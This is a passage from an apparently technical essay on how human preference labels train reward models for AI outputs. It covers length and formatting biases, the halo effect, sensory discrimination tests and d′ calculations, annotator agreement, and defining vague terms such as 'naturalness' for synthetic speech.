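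Cao and colleagues then estimated the weights that best predicted each model's choices from its attribute judgements. The weights matched closely when estimated from two halves of the same model's data (a reliability of 0.91 to 0.99), but less closely between models (an average correlation of 0.61). Seven human raters showed the same pattern on 21 disputed pairs. They agreed on the overall preference 58% of the time and on attributes 93% of the time, though the researchers had picked those pairs and attributes to make the differences easy to inspect.

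The 85.9% figure overstates how much the models agree about attributes, because it counts only the comparisons in which both models gave a definite answer and repeated it when the order of the answers was reversed. These were about 22% of the total. The overall choices were not filtered this way. When each attribute was judged only once, agreement fell to 69.5%. When "no clear difference" also counted as an answer, the models agreed less about attributes than about winners. They also agreed much less on some of the attributes that mattered most to their choices. When they chose different winners, they agreed 64% of the time on factual accuracy, compared with 92% on harmfulness. Judges therefore differ in how they think the answers compare on each attribute, as well as in how much weight they give it.

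### Visible cues and hidden qualities

Assessors often can't observe the quality they are asked to judge. A reader who doesn't know a subject can't tell whether an answer is factual, but can see that it is long, neatly laid out and full of figures. Psychologists describe this with the lens model of judgement, in which a person infers a hidden quality from visible cues. Each cue has one weight for how strongly it is associated with the quality and another for how heavily the person relies on it. A judgement is accurate to the extent that the two sets of weights match.

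If most assessors give length too much weight, their errors don't cancel out. Given two equally good answers, the majority will pick the longer one, and collecting more labels only makes that result more certain. The reward model then learns a score for the quality plus a bonus for length.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, looked for such cues in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants, who lived in 35 countries, first rated how important various qualities of an AI's answers were to them. The analysis used seven of these qualities, including factuality, creativity and safety. Participants then held a median of six conversations each. Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening prompt, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100, producing 29,347 scores. After each conversation, participants rated their favourite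 opening answer on the same seven qualities.

Chen and colleagues used automatic rules to measure twelve features of each answer. They designed seven of these to match the qualities in the survey. For factuality, for example, they counted numbers and capitalised words. The other five were features the survey did not mention, such as length, lists and refusal phrases. They compared only answers to the same prompt, and controlled for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen.

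Length had the strongest association with the scores. An answer one standard deviation longer than the alternatives scored 5.56 points higher. For comparison, the gap between a person's highest and lowest scores in a conversation was typically 52 points. Relevance to the prompt was associated with an increase of 3.69 points, lists and headings with an increase of 1.93, and phrases of refusal with a decrease of 2.14. Phrases of caution, the measure designed to match safety, were associated with an increase of only 0.05.

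Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints. Both associations were small (0.09 in standardised units), but the count of numbers and capitalised words barely predicted perceived factuality (0.01). Answers with lists and headings seemed more helpful and more creative to participants.

People did reward the qualities they said they valued when those qualities were measured by other people's perceptions. The researchers calculated how factual, creative or safe other participants had found each model. People who gave a quality higher priority gave higher scores to models that others found strong on it, an average effect of 0.93 rating points across the seven qualities. The effect vanished when the researchers matched each priority with the wrong quality, and it was close to zero, at 0.08, when they used their automatic measures of the right one.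 A survey answer such as "factual" therefore helps predict what people will reward, but they reward an impression of factuality, which partly follows length.

The same data separate the bias toward length from people's disagreement about it. Relative to the spread of each person's own scores, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If those weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people would prefer the shorter answer, other things being equal. Averaging over many people removes the variation but leaves the bias of 0.23. People's relative priorities among the seven abstract qualities did not predict who cared about length, but people whose comments in other conversations had asked for shorter answers gave it less weight.

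It is less certain whether the 0.23 is an error. The answers had a median length of 57 words, and about 13% of them stopped mid-sentence because the dataset's creators had capped their length. When answers are that short, a longer one may well contain more of what the person needed, so the result may not carry over to today's much longer answers. Nobody checked the facts, and a count of capitalised words is a poor substitute. The associations are also observational. Later in the conversations, when people compared two answers from the same model, the effect of length was 1.84 points, about a third as large. Longer answers tended to get higher ratings and seem more factual, but the analysis can't show how much of that impression is wrong.

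*Preferred, Not Safer*, a 2026 study of medical answers, found that preferred responses were systematically longer than rejected ones. But preference was negatively associated with scores on the safety-critical parts of a separate rubric, for both short and long descriptions of a patient's case. A reward model fitted to these preferences would tend to reward length rather than safety.

Length is the most studied of these cues, but reward models favour others too. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) examines paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) adds lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness (broad statements that touch on many aspects without addressing the question). It suggests that models learn some of these preferences because the features accompany preferred answers in the training data. For instance,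 jargon often appears in expert answers, so a model can learn to reward jargon without detecting expertise.

### One impression in several ratings

The halo effect limits how much a developer can avoid these problems by asking for several separate ratings. An assessor who likes an answer tends to rate it higher even on attributes that have little to do with why they liked it. Psychologists have documented this since 1920, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites their work as a reason to have a model judge each criterion separately.

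An assessor's overall impression can make ratings of unrelated attributes correlate. Suppose each rating is the sum of the true attribute, the assessor's overall impression and random error, all independent and with equal variance. Accuracy and clarity are then unrelated, but one person's ratings of them will have a correlation of 1/3. If all the assessors share the same impression, averaging their ratings removes the error and raises the correlation to 1/2. Averaging lowers the correlation only if the assessors' impressions differ. A reward model trained on such averages could produce separate scores for accuracy and clarity that both largely measure the same impression. This may partly explain why helpfulness and correctness were so strongly correlated in HelpSteer2.

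Halo is hard to measure because good qualities often do occur together. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) compared a rater's scores for language learners' writing with reference scores for complexity, logicality and willingness. The rater's overall score correlated with the reference scores at 0.75 to 0.76, slightly better than the rater's separate scores for the three aspects, at 0.70 to 0.74. The separate scores seem to have added little beyond the overall impression, but the reference scores also correlated strongly with each other, as they would if good writers tend to be good at everything.

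Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to remove that real overlap. He modelled each essay's general quality, each rater's severity and each criterion's difficulty, then checked whether the remaining errors on different criteria were still correlated. For 12 language models scoring Brazilian exam essays on five criteria, the average correlation was 0.26. Trained human raters also showed halo, but the amount depended heavily on the calculation. Their values were 0.00 to 0.26 when he modelled them alone and 0.36 to 0.59 when he modelled them together with the language models. Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether people or models show more halo.

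His test of a remedy gave a clearer result. When six of the cheaper models scored each criterion in a separate request, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six. This matters for developers who ask one model to fill in a whole rubric at once. Separate requests didn't remove the problem, though, perhaps because the model still reads the whole essay each time.

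An experiment can show halo more directly by changing an irrelevant detail. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) had a language model assess business models and added a line to the prompt naming a backer. Naming Peter Thiel or Elon Musk rather than an unknown person shifted the assessments by 12 to 13 percentage points. A famous backer might be weak evidence of a good business, so the shift may not be pure error, but the model was supposed to assess the business itself.

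Separate ratings can also be correlated because of what sensory scientists call dumping, in which assessors who notice something they have no scale for record it on the scales they do have.

### The missing reason

Even if every assessor saw the quality perfectly and used the same weights, the label would not show which attribute decided the choice. Ignoring random error, a vote for A in the example of the complete but unclear answer implies only that w₁ is greater than 0.6 × w₂. Weights of (1, 0), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) all satisfy this, but they describe people with quite different priorities.

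More labels narrow the range of possible explanations only if the attributes don't always vary together. When the differences between paired answers in two attributes have a correlation of ρ, estimating the attributes' separate weights takes roughly 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many labels as when they are uncorrelated. That is about 5 times as many at a correlation of 0.9 and 50 times as many at 0.99. If the more accurate answer is always the longer one, it is impossible to tell from any number of labels which feature people were rewarding, because both explanations predict the existing choices equally well. Their predictions differ only when the longer answer is less accurate.

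Giving a reward model some of the information missing from the labels can help it predict them. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models as reward models on Anthropic's public preference data. None reached 0.74 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers also gave the models four numbers for each response, describing its length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal and how closely it matched the prompt, the best score rose to 0.84, although each feature had only a weak effect by itself. The models could have worked out these numbers from the text, but training on the labels alone had apparently not taught them to. The improvement was only in predicting the labels, including their biases.

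The assessors' reasons contain more information than their choices alone. In the experiments on flawed critiques in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues also trained two small models to write critiques. The models earned a reward for picking the right response, and a bonus if the main points of their critique matched those in a person's critique. After training, they picked the right response more often than models trained only on the choices. But written critiques are expensive, and most preference datasets don't include them.

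### What a larger model might recover

A good reply to much of this is that a large model reads the whole text of both answers, so nobody has to specify the attributes. Differences in how the attributes are weighted average out. In a big enough dataset, attributes that usually occur together will occur separately often enough for the model to distinguish them. On this view, a single overall label does teach the quality, though slowly.

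Some results support the reply. Cao and colleagues compared retraining a judge on preference labels with keeping its attribute judgements fixed and learning how to weigh them. With 256 labels from each of 17 datasets, reweighting worked better. It raised accuracy by 1.7 to 4.1 percentage points for the four models tested, while retraining changed it by between −2.1 and +1.9. With all 35,156 training pairs, retraining did better for three of the four models. For the smallest model, it raised accuracy by 9.2 points, compared with 5.7 for reweighting. The larger dataset evidently contained information that a fixed list of attributes and weights could not capture. Similarly, in PRISM, a more flexible model of everyone's ratings improved predictions of held-out choices by 1.11 percentage points, while the most useful information about individual users added 0.13.

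A preference for length is not inevitable. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics problems, whose answers can be made longer or shorter without becoming wrong. A reward model built on DeBERTa, an older language model, favoured the longer versions, but some state-of-the-art reward models penalised them. This is some progress, but those models' scores still depend on length.

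A larger model doesn't correct mistakes that assessors share. If most people take length as a sign of accuracy, the larger model will predict their choices better by doing the same. Reward models are usually tested on how well they predict new labels from similar people, so the model's score will rise whether or not it has learned to judge accuracy.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that a fixed set of test answers can't settle it either, even if the true quality of every answer is known. They subtracted a length penalty from a reward model's score and trained a small language model on the result. The responses became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. When they trained without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change. Presumably the reward model already gave higher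 scores to confident answers, and the penalty made confidence a more effective way to raise the score. A test on existing answers could have shown only that the score no longer depended on length. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than replaced it with another.

Two kinds of evidence would support the claim that a reward model has learned the quality. One is how it scores pairs where the answer with more of the quality has fewer of its usual cues, such as a short correct answer and a long wrong one. This test needs a measure of the quality other than the same assessors' preferences. The other is how policies behave after training to maximise the model's score. Lamparth and colleagues recommend starting from at least two different policies and reporting changes in length,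 confidence and flattery alongside correctness.

Repeating such tests with progressively more labels would also help identify the cause of any remaining error. If the error arises because people's weights vary or attributes overlap, it should keep shrinking as developers add varied pairs. If assessors share a misleading cue, the error should level off, and more labels of the same kind would not reduce it further.

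## Testing whether people can tell two outputs apart

When two annotators disagree about which of two synthetic voices sounds more natural, they may want different things from a voice, or they may hear no difference and be guessing. Their labels look the same in both cases. A similar problem arises when a company changes a recipe and wants to know whether consumers will notice, which *The observed variance of dʹ estimates* (Hautus, van Hout and colleagues) describes as a common task in sensory science. Sensory scientists use discrimination tests, which ask people to tell samples apart rather than say which they like.

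### Four tests with a right answer

Suppose a developer has added a faint hiss to a voice recording and wants to know whether listeners can hear it. There are four common ways to find out:

- In 2-AFC (two-alternative forced choice), the listener hears the plain and the hissy recording in random order and picks the one with more hiss.
- In 3-AFC, the listener hears three recordings, two plain and one hissy, and picks the one with the most hiss.
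- In a triangle test, the listener also hears three recordings, two of them alike, but picks the odd one out without knowing what the difference is.
- In a duo-trio test, the listener hears a reference recording and then two more, and picks the one that matches the reference.

Listeners must answer even if they are unsure. The developer prepared the recordings and so knows whether each answer is right. Someone who guesses is right half the time in 2-AFC and duo-trio, and a third of the time in 3-AFC and the triangle test. If 20 listeners each take a 2-AFC test once, guessing alone would produce 15 or more right answers about 2% of the time, and 14 or more about 6% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the developer needs at least 15 right answers to conclude that listeners can hear the hiss.

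The count shows whether people can perceive a difference, and d-prime (d′), the gap between the samples' average impressions in units of the noise, estimates how large it is. For 2-AFC, the simplest case of Thurstone's rule gives the probability of a right answer as p = Φ(d′/√2), so

d′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations. With 15 right answers out of 20, p is 0.75, Φ⁻¹(0.75) is 0.67 and d′ is 0.95. DTU's *sensR part1 examples*, teaching code from the Technical University of Denmark, describes a d′ of 4 as an obvious difference, 1 as confusable and 0.2 as almost indistinguishable.

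The other tests have their own formulas, and ASTM's *Standard Practice for Estimating Thurstonian Discriminal Distances* (2003) provides tables for converting the share of correct answers into d′. In theory, two samples have the same d′ whichever test people take. A developer could therefore compare trained listeners who took one test with ordinary users who took another.

### Why an unnamed difference is harder to find

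According to ASTM's tables, a d′ of 1 produces about 76% correct answers in 2-AFC, 63% in 3-AFC, 58% in duo-trio and 42% in the triangle test. The gap between 3-AFC and the triangle test is puzzling, because both can use the same three samples and offer the same chance of guessing correctly.

DTU's code includes results from eight studies that used both the 3-AFC test and the triangle test on the same products. In the largest study, people were right in 539 of 720 3-AFC trials but only 363 of 720 triangle trials. If everyone either perceives a difference or guesses, these counts imply that 62% of people perceived it in the 3-AFC test and 26% in the triangle test. The percentages should be similar because the products were the same, so that assumption seems to be wrong.

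The Dutch psychologist Jan Frijters answered this puzzle in "The Paradox of Discriminatory Nondiscriminators Resolved". Schifferstein (2022) explains in *Jan E.R. Frijters (1947–2022)* that the 3-AFC task is easier because people already know whether to look for the strongest or the weakest sample.

For example, suppose two plain recordings make impressions of −0.9 and 0.4 on a listener's internal scale of hissiness, and the hissy recording makes an impression of 1.0. A listener looking for the most hiss correctly picks the hissy recording. With the same impressions, a listener looking for the odd one out first finds the two recordings that seem most alike. Those are the ones at 0.4 and 1.0, so the listener wrongly picks the plain recording at −0.9.

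The mathematics is simplest for duo-trio. Suppose the reference is a plain recording. The listener picks whichever of the other two seems closer to it. This choice is right if the hissy recording seems hissier than the other plain one and the midpoint between them is above the reference. It is also right if both of these statements are false. Their probabilities are a = Φ(d′/√2) and b = Φ(d′/√6), and they are independent, so

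P(right) = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) = ½ + 2(a − ½)(b − ½)

This is equivalent to the formula in Christensen's *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR* (2023). At a d′ of 1, a is 0.76 and b is 0.66, so the probability of a right answer is 58%. In 2-AFC, that probability is a. When the difference is small, a and b are both only slightly above ½, and the product of the amounts by which they exceed ½ is tiny. A weak difference therefore barely changes the number of right answers in a duo-trio test, and the same is true of the triangle test.

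Converting the counts to d′ removes most of the discrepancy between the 3-AFC and triangle tests. In the largest of the eight studies, d′ is 1.43 from 3-AFC and 1.49 from the triangle test. In the other seven, the two estimates differ by at most about 0.1.

Frijters (1980), in *Three-stimulus procedures in olfactory psychophysics*, tested the explanation on 18 employees of a poultry research institute, who sniffed paper strips dipped in different concentrations of a fragrance chemical. In comparisons of the weakest concentration with the standard one, they were right 54% to 57% of the time when looking for the odd strip, and 80% to 91% when looking for the strongest or weakest. But d′ rose at a similar rate under both instructions, by 3.90 and 3.56 for each tenfold increase in concentration. The experiment was small and could easily have missed a real difference of 15% between those rates.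 Even so, d′ was far more consistent across the instructions than the raw percentages were.

Frijters also gave people three identical strips. When they had to name the strongest, they chose the first strip 43% of the time and the last only 20%, probably because the nose adapts to a smell. Order can also affect judgements of AI outputs. The small language models usually picked whichever answer came second, so a developer should randomise the order.

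### How many judgements a test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a difference that exists. Christensen gives an approximate formula for the number of judgements needed. For 80% power at the 5% level, it is

n = [(0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) + 1.64 × √(p₀(1 − p₀))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is the share of right answers from guessing and p₁ is the share expected if the difference is real. The table applies the formula to two sizes of difference.

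| Test | Is the attribute named? | Right by guessing | Right at d′ = 1 | Judgements needed at d′ = 1 | Judgements needed at d′ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-AFC | Yes | 50% | 76% | 21 | 79 |
| 3-AFC | Yes | 33% | 63% | 16 | 65 |
| Triangle | No | 33% | 42% | 198 | About 2,750 |
| Duo-trio | No | 50% | 58% | 225 | About 3,100 |

Unnamed tests need about 10 times as many judgements as named ones at a d′ of 1, and about 40 times as many at 0.5. 3-AFC needs the fewest judgements, but each one uses three samples, so at a d′ of 1 it takes 48 samples in total, compared with 42 for 2-AFC.

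These figures are slightly too low because the formula is approximate. An exact calculation gives 23 judgements instead of 21 for 2-AFC at a d′ of 1. For a triangle test at a d′ of 0.9, Christensen reports 297 instead of 291. He adds that increasing the number of judgements from 297 to 300 would reduce the power from 80% to 77%, because the pass mark can only rise by whole answers. The free software package sensR, which he co-wrote, does the exact calculation.

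Small triangle tests will usually miss a difference with a d′ of 1. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's table *Triangle Test for Difference* lists 15 right answers from 30 people as the minimum for the 5% significance level, but at this d′ they would give only 12 or 13 on average. Tests that don't name the attribute, such as the triangle test, also measure d′ less precisely than tests that do, such as 2-AFC. In examples from *Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods* (2024), 76 right answers out of 100 in 2-AFC and 42 out of 100 in the triangle test both imply a d′ of about 1, but the 95% confidence interval is about 0.6 to 1.4 for 2-AFC and 0.4 to 1.6 for the triangle test.

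All these calculations assume that each person judges once. If ten annotators each judge 20 pairs, the results provide less information about people in general than if 200 annotators each judge one pair. ASTM says that repeated judgements need a different analysis.

### What agreement implies about preference labels

Developers rarely run discrimination tests on preference data, but they often know how frequently two annotators agree. Suppose that every pair of outputs has a better member, that all pairs are equally hard, and that annotators make independent errors. If each annotator picks the better output with probability p, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

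agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If two raters agree on 70% of pairs, the probability p that each picks the better output is (1 + √0.4)/2, or about 82%, and d′ is about 1.27. By the same calculation, the students who agreed on only 54% of pairs of short stories would have picked the better story about 64% of the time, giving a d′ of about 0.5.

The least realistic assumption is that all pairs are equally difficult. Annotators would also agree on 70% of pairs if 40% were obvious and they guessed on the other 60%. They would then pick the better output 70% of the time instead of 82%, and d′ would be 0 for most pairs. If annotators are at least as likely to be right as wrong on every pair, 70% agreement is compatible with any average accuracy from 70% to 82%. Even a perfect reward model would match a single annotator's choices only 82% of the time if all pairs were equally difficult, and 70% of the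 time if the dataset mixed obvious pairs with guesses.

Adding a third annotator for each pair doesn't help to distinguish the two datasets. Three people choosing between two outputs are either unanimous or split two to one, so the agreement rate already determines how often they are unanimous. In both datasets, that is 55% of the time. Five annotators would be unanimous on about 36% of pairs if all were equally hard, and 44% if the pairs were a mixture of obvious ones and coin tosses. A developer could find out which is the case by paying for five labels on a sample of a few hundred pairs, rather than on all of them.

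If the other assumptions fail, the estimate of d′ can be too high or too low. If annotators share a bias toward long answers, they will agree more often without being more accurate. If they have different priorities, they will agree less often even though each sees the difference clearly, as happened when language models judged the two home workout answers. A d′ calculated from agreement is therefore best read as a measure of how consistently people order the outputs, since it doesn't show what they are responding to.

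### Choosing a test for a quality

A named test is the obvious choice for a concrete attribute. The developer can add hiss to a recording, lengthen an answer or remove a fact from it, and then ask which version has more of the attribute. The judges know what to look for, the developer knows the right answer in advance, and about 20 judgements are enough when d′ is 1.

Naming an abstract quality helps much less if people interpret the name differently. Suppose two voices differ by a d′ of 1 in how closely they resemble a recording of a person, and the developer asks which is more natural. Eighty percent of listeners take "natural" to mean lifelike, while the other 20% take it to mean relaxed and find the less lifelike voice more relaxed, also by a d′ of 1. The share choosing the more lifelike voice then falls from 76% to 66%, the apparent d′ falls to 0.57, and the number of judgements needed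 rises from 21 to about 62. If listeners were split equally between the two meanings, 50% would choose each voice, the same result as if nobody could hear a difference.

A triangle test avoids this problem because listeners don't need to agree on a word. But it detects any difference, including differences unrelated to naturalness, such as volume. Running both tests and comparing d′ can still be useful. If d′ is high in the triangle test and low in the named test, listeners can hear a difference but don't consistently describe it as a difference in naturalness. The developer should then clarify the term or check whether the voices differ in some other way. If both values are low, a better definition of "natural" is unlikely to help much with those voices.

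Unnamed tests need to be adapted for AI outputs. Two cups from the same batch of soup taste slightly different to the same person, but two copies of a text are identical, so anyone can find the odd one out by comparing the words. The test makes more sense for comparing two models or two versions of a model. An assessor could read three fresh answers, two from one model and one from the other, and pick the odd one out. The resulting d′ measures the gap between the models relative to both the variation among each model's own answers and the noise in perception, so it applies to the models and not to any particular pair of answers.

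Preference is different because neither choice is wrong. If 76% of people prefer output A, the 2-AFC formula still gives a d′ of 1, but that result can arise in different ways. For example, each person might choose A 76% of the time, or 76% of people might firmly prefer A while 24% firmly prefer B. Asking the same people again would help to separate these cases, because they would repeat their choice about 64% of the time in the first case and always in the second. Most preference datasets can't separate the cases because they have only one label per comparison. A result of 50% also doesn't show that people can't tell the outputs apart, since they may simply be divided over which is better.

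### Pairs that people can't tell apart

A developer has to choose a threshold for d′, because no value marks a natural boundary between perceptible and imperceptible differences. A d′ of 1 is reasonable if each pair will get only one label, because about a quarter of the labels will already be wrong for pairs at that threshold. A lower threshold makes sense if several people will judge each pair.

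A failed discrimination test doesn't show that a pair is below the threshold. If 11 of 20 listeners pick the right recording in 2-AFC, d′ is 0.18, but by ASTM's method the 95% confidence interval extends to about 0.96. To show that a difference is small, a developer needs a similarity test, which checks whether d′ is convincingly below a chosen limit. This can take many judgements. In Christensen's example, a duo-trio test with 100 judgements is meant to show that people are right less than two-thirds of the time. The test has a 96% chance of succeeding if they are guessing, but only 38% if they are right 60% of the time. Testing every pair in a large dataset this way would take too many judgements, but a developer could test a sample from each type of comparison, such as between two versions of the same model.

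One way to handle pairs below the threshold is to let annotators call them ties. *Thurstonian Models for Sensory Discrimination* (2023), the manual for sensR, includes a method, 2-AC, for tests in which people may answer that they perceive no difference. In its model, a person calls a tie when the gap between two impressions is smaller than a margin τ. The probability of choosing A is then Φ((d′ − τ)/√2), and the probability of choosing B is Φ((−d′ − τ)/√2).

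Suppose 50% of annotators choose A, 20% choose B and 30% call a tie. Solving the two equations gives a d′ of 0.60 and a τ of 0.60. If the developer ignores the ties, A wins 71% of the remaining choices, which exaggerates d′ to 0.80. Counting each tie as half a vote for each output gives A 65% and a d′ of 0.54, which is much closer to 0.60. Developers can train a reward model on ties in a similar way by setting its target for them to a 50% chance of either choice. This discourages the model from giving very different scores to outputs that people find equally good.

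Annotators differ in how readily they call ties, and a tired annotator may call one to avoid reading closely. Ties also lose some information that forced choices preserve, because people who feel they are guessing are often right slightly more than half the time. In the example, the annotators who called a tie would have chosen A about 54% of the time if forced to choose. This loss of information is small, so allowing ties seems sensible for most preference data, provided the developer checks that no annotator uses them much more often than others.

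Dropping pairs that annotators can't reliably tell apart is simpler, and it suits a test set, where a reward model shouldn't be penalized for failing to predict random choices. In training data, it removes comparisons that could teach the model fine distinctions, which matter more as policies improve and their outputs become more alike. Developers also tend to drop pairs because annotators disagreed about them, as NVIDIA did with the most disputed prompts in HelpSteer2. This removes pairs whose differences nobody could perceive, but also pairs whose differences annotators saw and valued differently, which contain information about what people want.

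The remaining option is to collect more labels, but the cost rises quickly as d′ falls. For the majority to favour the better output at least 95% of the time, a developer needs 9 annotators per pair at a d′ of 1, about 35 at 0.5 and more than 200 at 0.2. This is worth paying for mainly for a small test set on a very important quality. For training, the money is usually better spent on single labels for many new pairs, because a reward model can average out independent errors across similar pairs. If the quality hardly varies in the existing outputs, the developer can also generate pairs that differ more in it, as long as some are close enough to resemble the pairs the reward model will later score.

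## Breaking an abstract quality into defined terms

Assessors detect a difference more easily when they are told which attribute to judge, but only if they all understand the attribute's name in the same way. "Natural" needs much more explanation than "sweet". A sensory lexicon therefore includes a definition, a method of judging and reference samples for each term. People who evaluate speech and text have mostly worked without such a lexicon.

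### How loosely people define "natural" and "fluent"

Developers of synthetic voices usually report a mean opinion score, the average of listeners' ratings from 1 to 5. Kirkland, Mehta and colleagues surveyed papers from two speech conferences and found that most did not report the instructions to listeners or the labels on the scale (*Stuck in the MOS pit*, 2023). It was often unclear whether listeners had rated naturalness or overall quality. Shirali-Shahreza asked listeners what they had taken "naturalness" to mean and got different, sometimes contradictory answers (*How Should We Define Voice Naturalness*, 2023).

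Written definitions of naturalness differ too. *NüshuVoice* (2026) defines it as how humanlike and fluent the audio sounds, including its smoothness and acoustic quality. *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026) defines it as sounding "as if from a native target-language speaker". A clear recording of a fluent speaker with a foreign accent should do well under the first definition and badly under the second. *What is Naturalness?* (Pandey, Le Maguer and Harte, 2025) distinguishes two broader meanings: likeness to a human and appropriateness for the use. A cartoon robot's voice could be appropriate without being humanlike.

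"Fluency" in text is no clearer. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) reports an analysis that split what researchers called fluency into 15 different criteria. *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025), a set of test questions for language models, defined fluency for its annotators as "the ease and naturalness with which the text conveys information". This definition is circular when combined with the one in *NüshuVoice*.

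The wording matters in practice. Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?*, had 320 people rate English sentences spoken by 20 Japanese learners and 4 Americans. Separate groups each answered one of four versions of the question. The table gives their average ratings for recordings that the researchers had cleaned up but not otherwise processed.

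| "Rate how … it sounds" | English listeners: American accent | English listeners: Japanese accent | Japanese listeners: American accent | Japanese listeners: Japanese accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| natural | 4.28 | 2.75 | 4.23 | 3.33 |
| human-like | 3.95 | 2.89 | 4.00 | 3.65 |
| natural as native speech | 3.96 | 2.51 | 4.18 | 2.78 |
| natural as non-native speech | 3.96 | 2.91 | 3.54 | 3.10 |

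All of these recordings were of real people, but English listeners still rated the Japanese accent 1.53 points lower when asked about naturalness and 1.06 points lower when asked about human-likeness. Japanese listeners, who had probably heard the accent more often, rated it 0.90 points lower for naturalness and 0.35 points lower for human-likeness.

Asking about human-likeness also made the ratings more sensitive to faults in the audio. Onda and colleagues passed the same recordings through several programs that take speech apart and rebuild it. Japanese listeners rated the accented speech from the worst program 0.59 points below the original for human-likeness, but only 0.13 points below for naturalness as non-native speech. The more precise question gave a better measurement, though accent still influenced the ratings.

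The same confusion can affect reward models. UTMOS, a widely used program that predicts naturalness ratings, gave higher scores to the more proficient learners. Some developers have used such predictors as rewards, and a voice trained this way could drift toward a native accent even if no one asked for one.

### From samples to a list of terms

Lawless and Civille (2013), in *Developing Lexicons*, divide the work into preparation, in which the organisers choose panellists, samples and a procedure, and development, in which the panel produces the terms. Put together with the steps that Suwonsichon lists, the process runs roughly as follows:

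1. Gather samples that cover the whole range of the product, including unusual ones.
2. Have the panellists try them and write down every word that describes a difference.
3. Merge words that mean the same thing, and drop words that only express liking.
4. Define each remaining term.
5. Fix how to judge it, such as how much to put in the mouth and when to give the score.
6. Attach reference samples that show what the term means and, usually, what certain points on its scale mean.
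7. Try the list on new samples and revise it.

Much of this work is choosing samples, as a lexicon for brewed coffee shows. The researchers collected 105 coffees from 14 countries and split them into four sets. They drafted the terms using 13 fairly similar coffees, then added more using 45 commercial coffees and 27 with unusual flavours. They used the last 20, which were also similar to each other, to check that the terms could describe small differences. The final lexicon had 110 terms.

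Suwonsichon regards general lexicons made from 5 to 14 samples as "initial", because other samples may reveal more attributes. One group built a black walnut lexicon from seven cultivars, and researchers who later examined three more had to add a banana-like flavour. A lexicon based on one language model's answers may likewise lack terms for the next model's faults. A questionnaire need not include every term in a long lexicon, however. In one soy sauce lexicon, 19 of the 88 terms were enough to distinguish naturally brewed sauces from chemically produced ones.

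The fifth step is easy to neglect, but how people judge an attribute can change the result. *Smooth Sensations* (De Wijk, Terpstra and colleagues, 2010) reports that custard seemed creamier as bite size rose from 2 to 11 millilitres, and that more complex tongue movements raised creaminess by up to 75%. Two panels with different eating habits could therefore give the same custard different scores. For an AI answer, the equivalent instruction might specify whether assessors should look up each fact or rely on what they already know.

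*Beyond Naturalness* (Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest thing to a sensory lexicon for synthetic speech. It breaks naturalness into ten terms, including correct sounds, stress on the right syllable, the placement of breaks between phrases, and whether a human could physically have produced the audio. Three linguists tried the guidelines on 50 samples, reviewed their disagreements together and helped refine the wording. Five of the terms began with three levels, roughly "bad", "slightly off" and "fine", but the linguists could not reliably tell the two faulty levels apart, so the team merged them.

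On the final 860 clips, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.82 for stress on the right syllable down to 0.47 for intonation and 0.46 for expressiveness. These figures are probably higher than they would be for ordinary synthetic speech, because the team inserted errors on purpose and, when balancing the set, favoured clips on which the linguists agreed. The differences between terms are still informative. Linguists can look up which syllable to stress in a dictionary, but they have no reference book for how expressive a sentence should be. Splitting naturalness into parts produced some terms that people could judge very consistently and others that were nearly as vague as naturalness itself.

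### Rules for a usable term

First, a term should not express how much the rater likes something. *Techniques and Challenges in Speech Synthesis* (2017) raises the concern that listeners who rate naturalness are partly reporting how much they like the voice. Even a careful definition can depend on liking. The guidelines in *Beyond Naturalness* ask whether the breaks between phrases fit the structure of the sentence and whether they make for "a pleasant listening experience". Raters who enjoy dramatic pauses will answer the second question differently from those who don't. To fix this, the guidelines could drop that question and ask only whether any break falls inside a phrase, as in "It was a … beautiful day".

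A term should also describe one thing. In the listening test for *SpeechSplice* (2026), a method for controlling pronunciation, people rated "naturalness and acoustic quality" on a single scale, where 4 meant "Slightly unnatural, but high quality". This scale has no obvious score for a lifelike voice on a crackling phone line. Separate scales for how lifelike the voice is and how much noise surrounds it would solve this. A criterion such as "the answer is accurate and concise" has the same problem, and an automatic verifier may check only accuracy or only concision.

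Terms should not overlap. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), which presents a rubric for judging explanations, considered including fluency but dropped it. One existing definition of fluency covered whether sentences were grammatical, non-repetitive and clear, which overlapped with two narrower terms already in the rubric, grammaticality and conciseness. Keeping all three would have counted a single grammar mistake twice.

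Two terms can be correlated without overlapping in meaning. Thick foods are often sticky too, but whipped cream is thick without being very sticky, so a panel can use both terms. A practical test is whether someone could make a sample with a lot of one attribute and little of the other. When distinct terms are easy to confuse, their definitions can include what to ignore. Bamgbose and colleagues have one term for stress on the wrong syllable of a word and another for emphasis on the wrong word in a sentence, and they warn raters in their guidelines not to mix them up.

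### Taking creaminess apart

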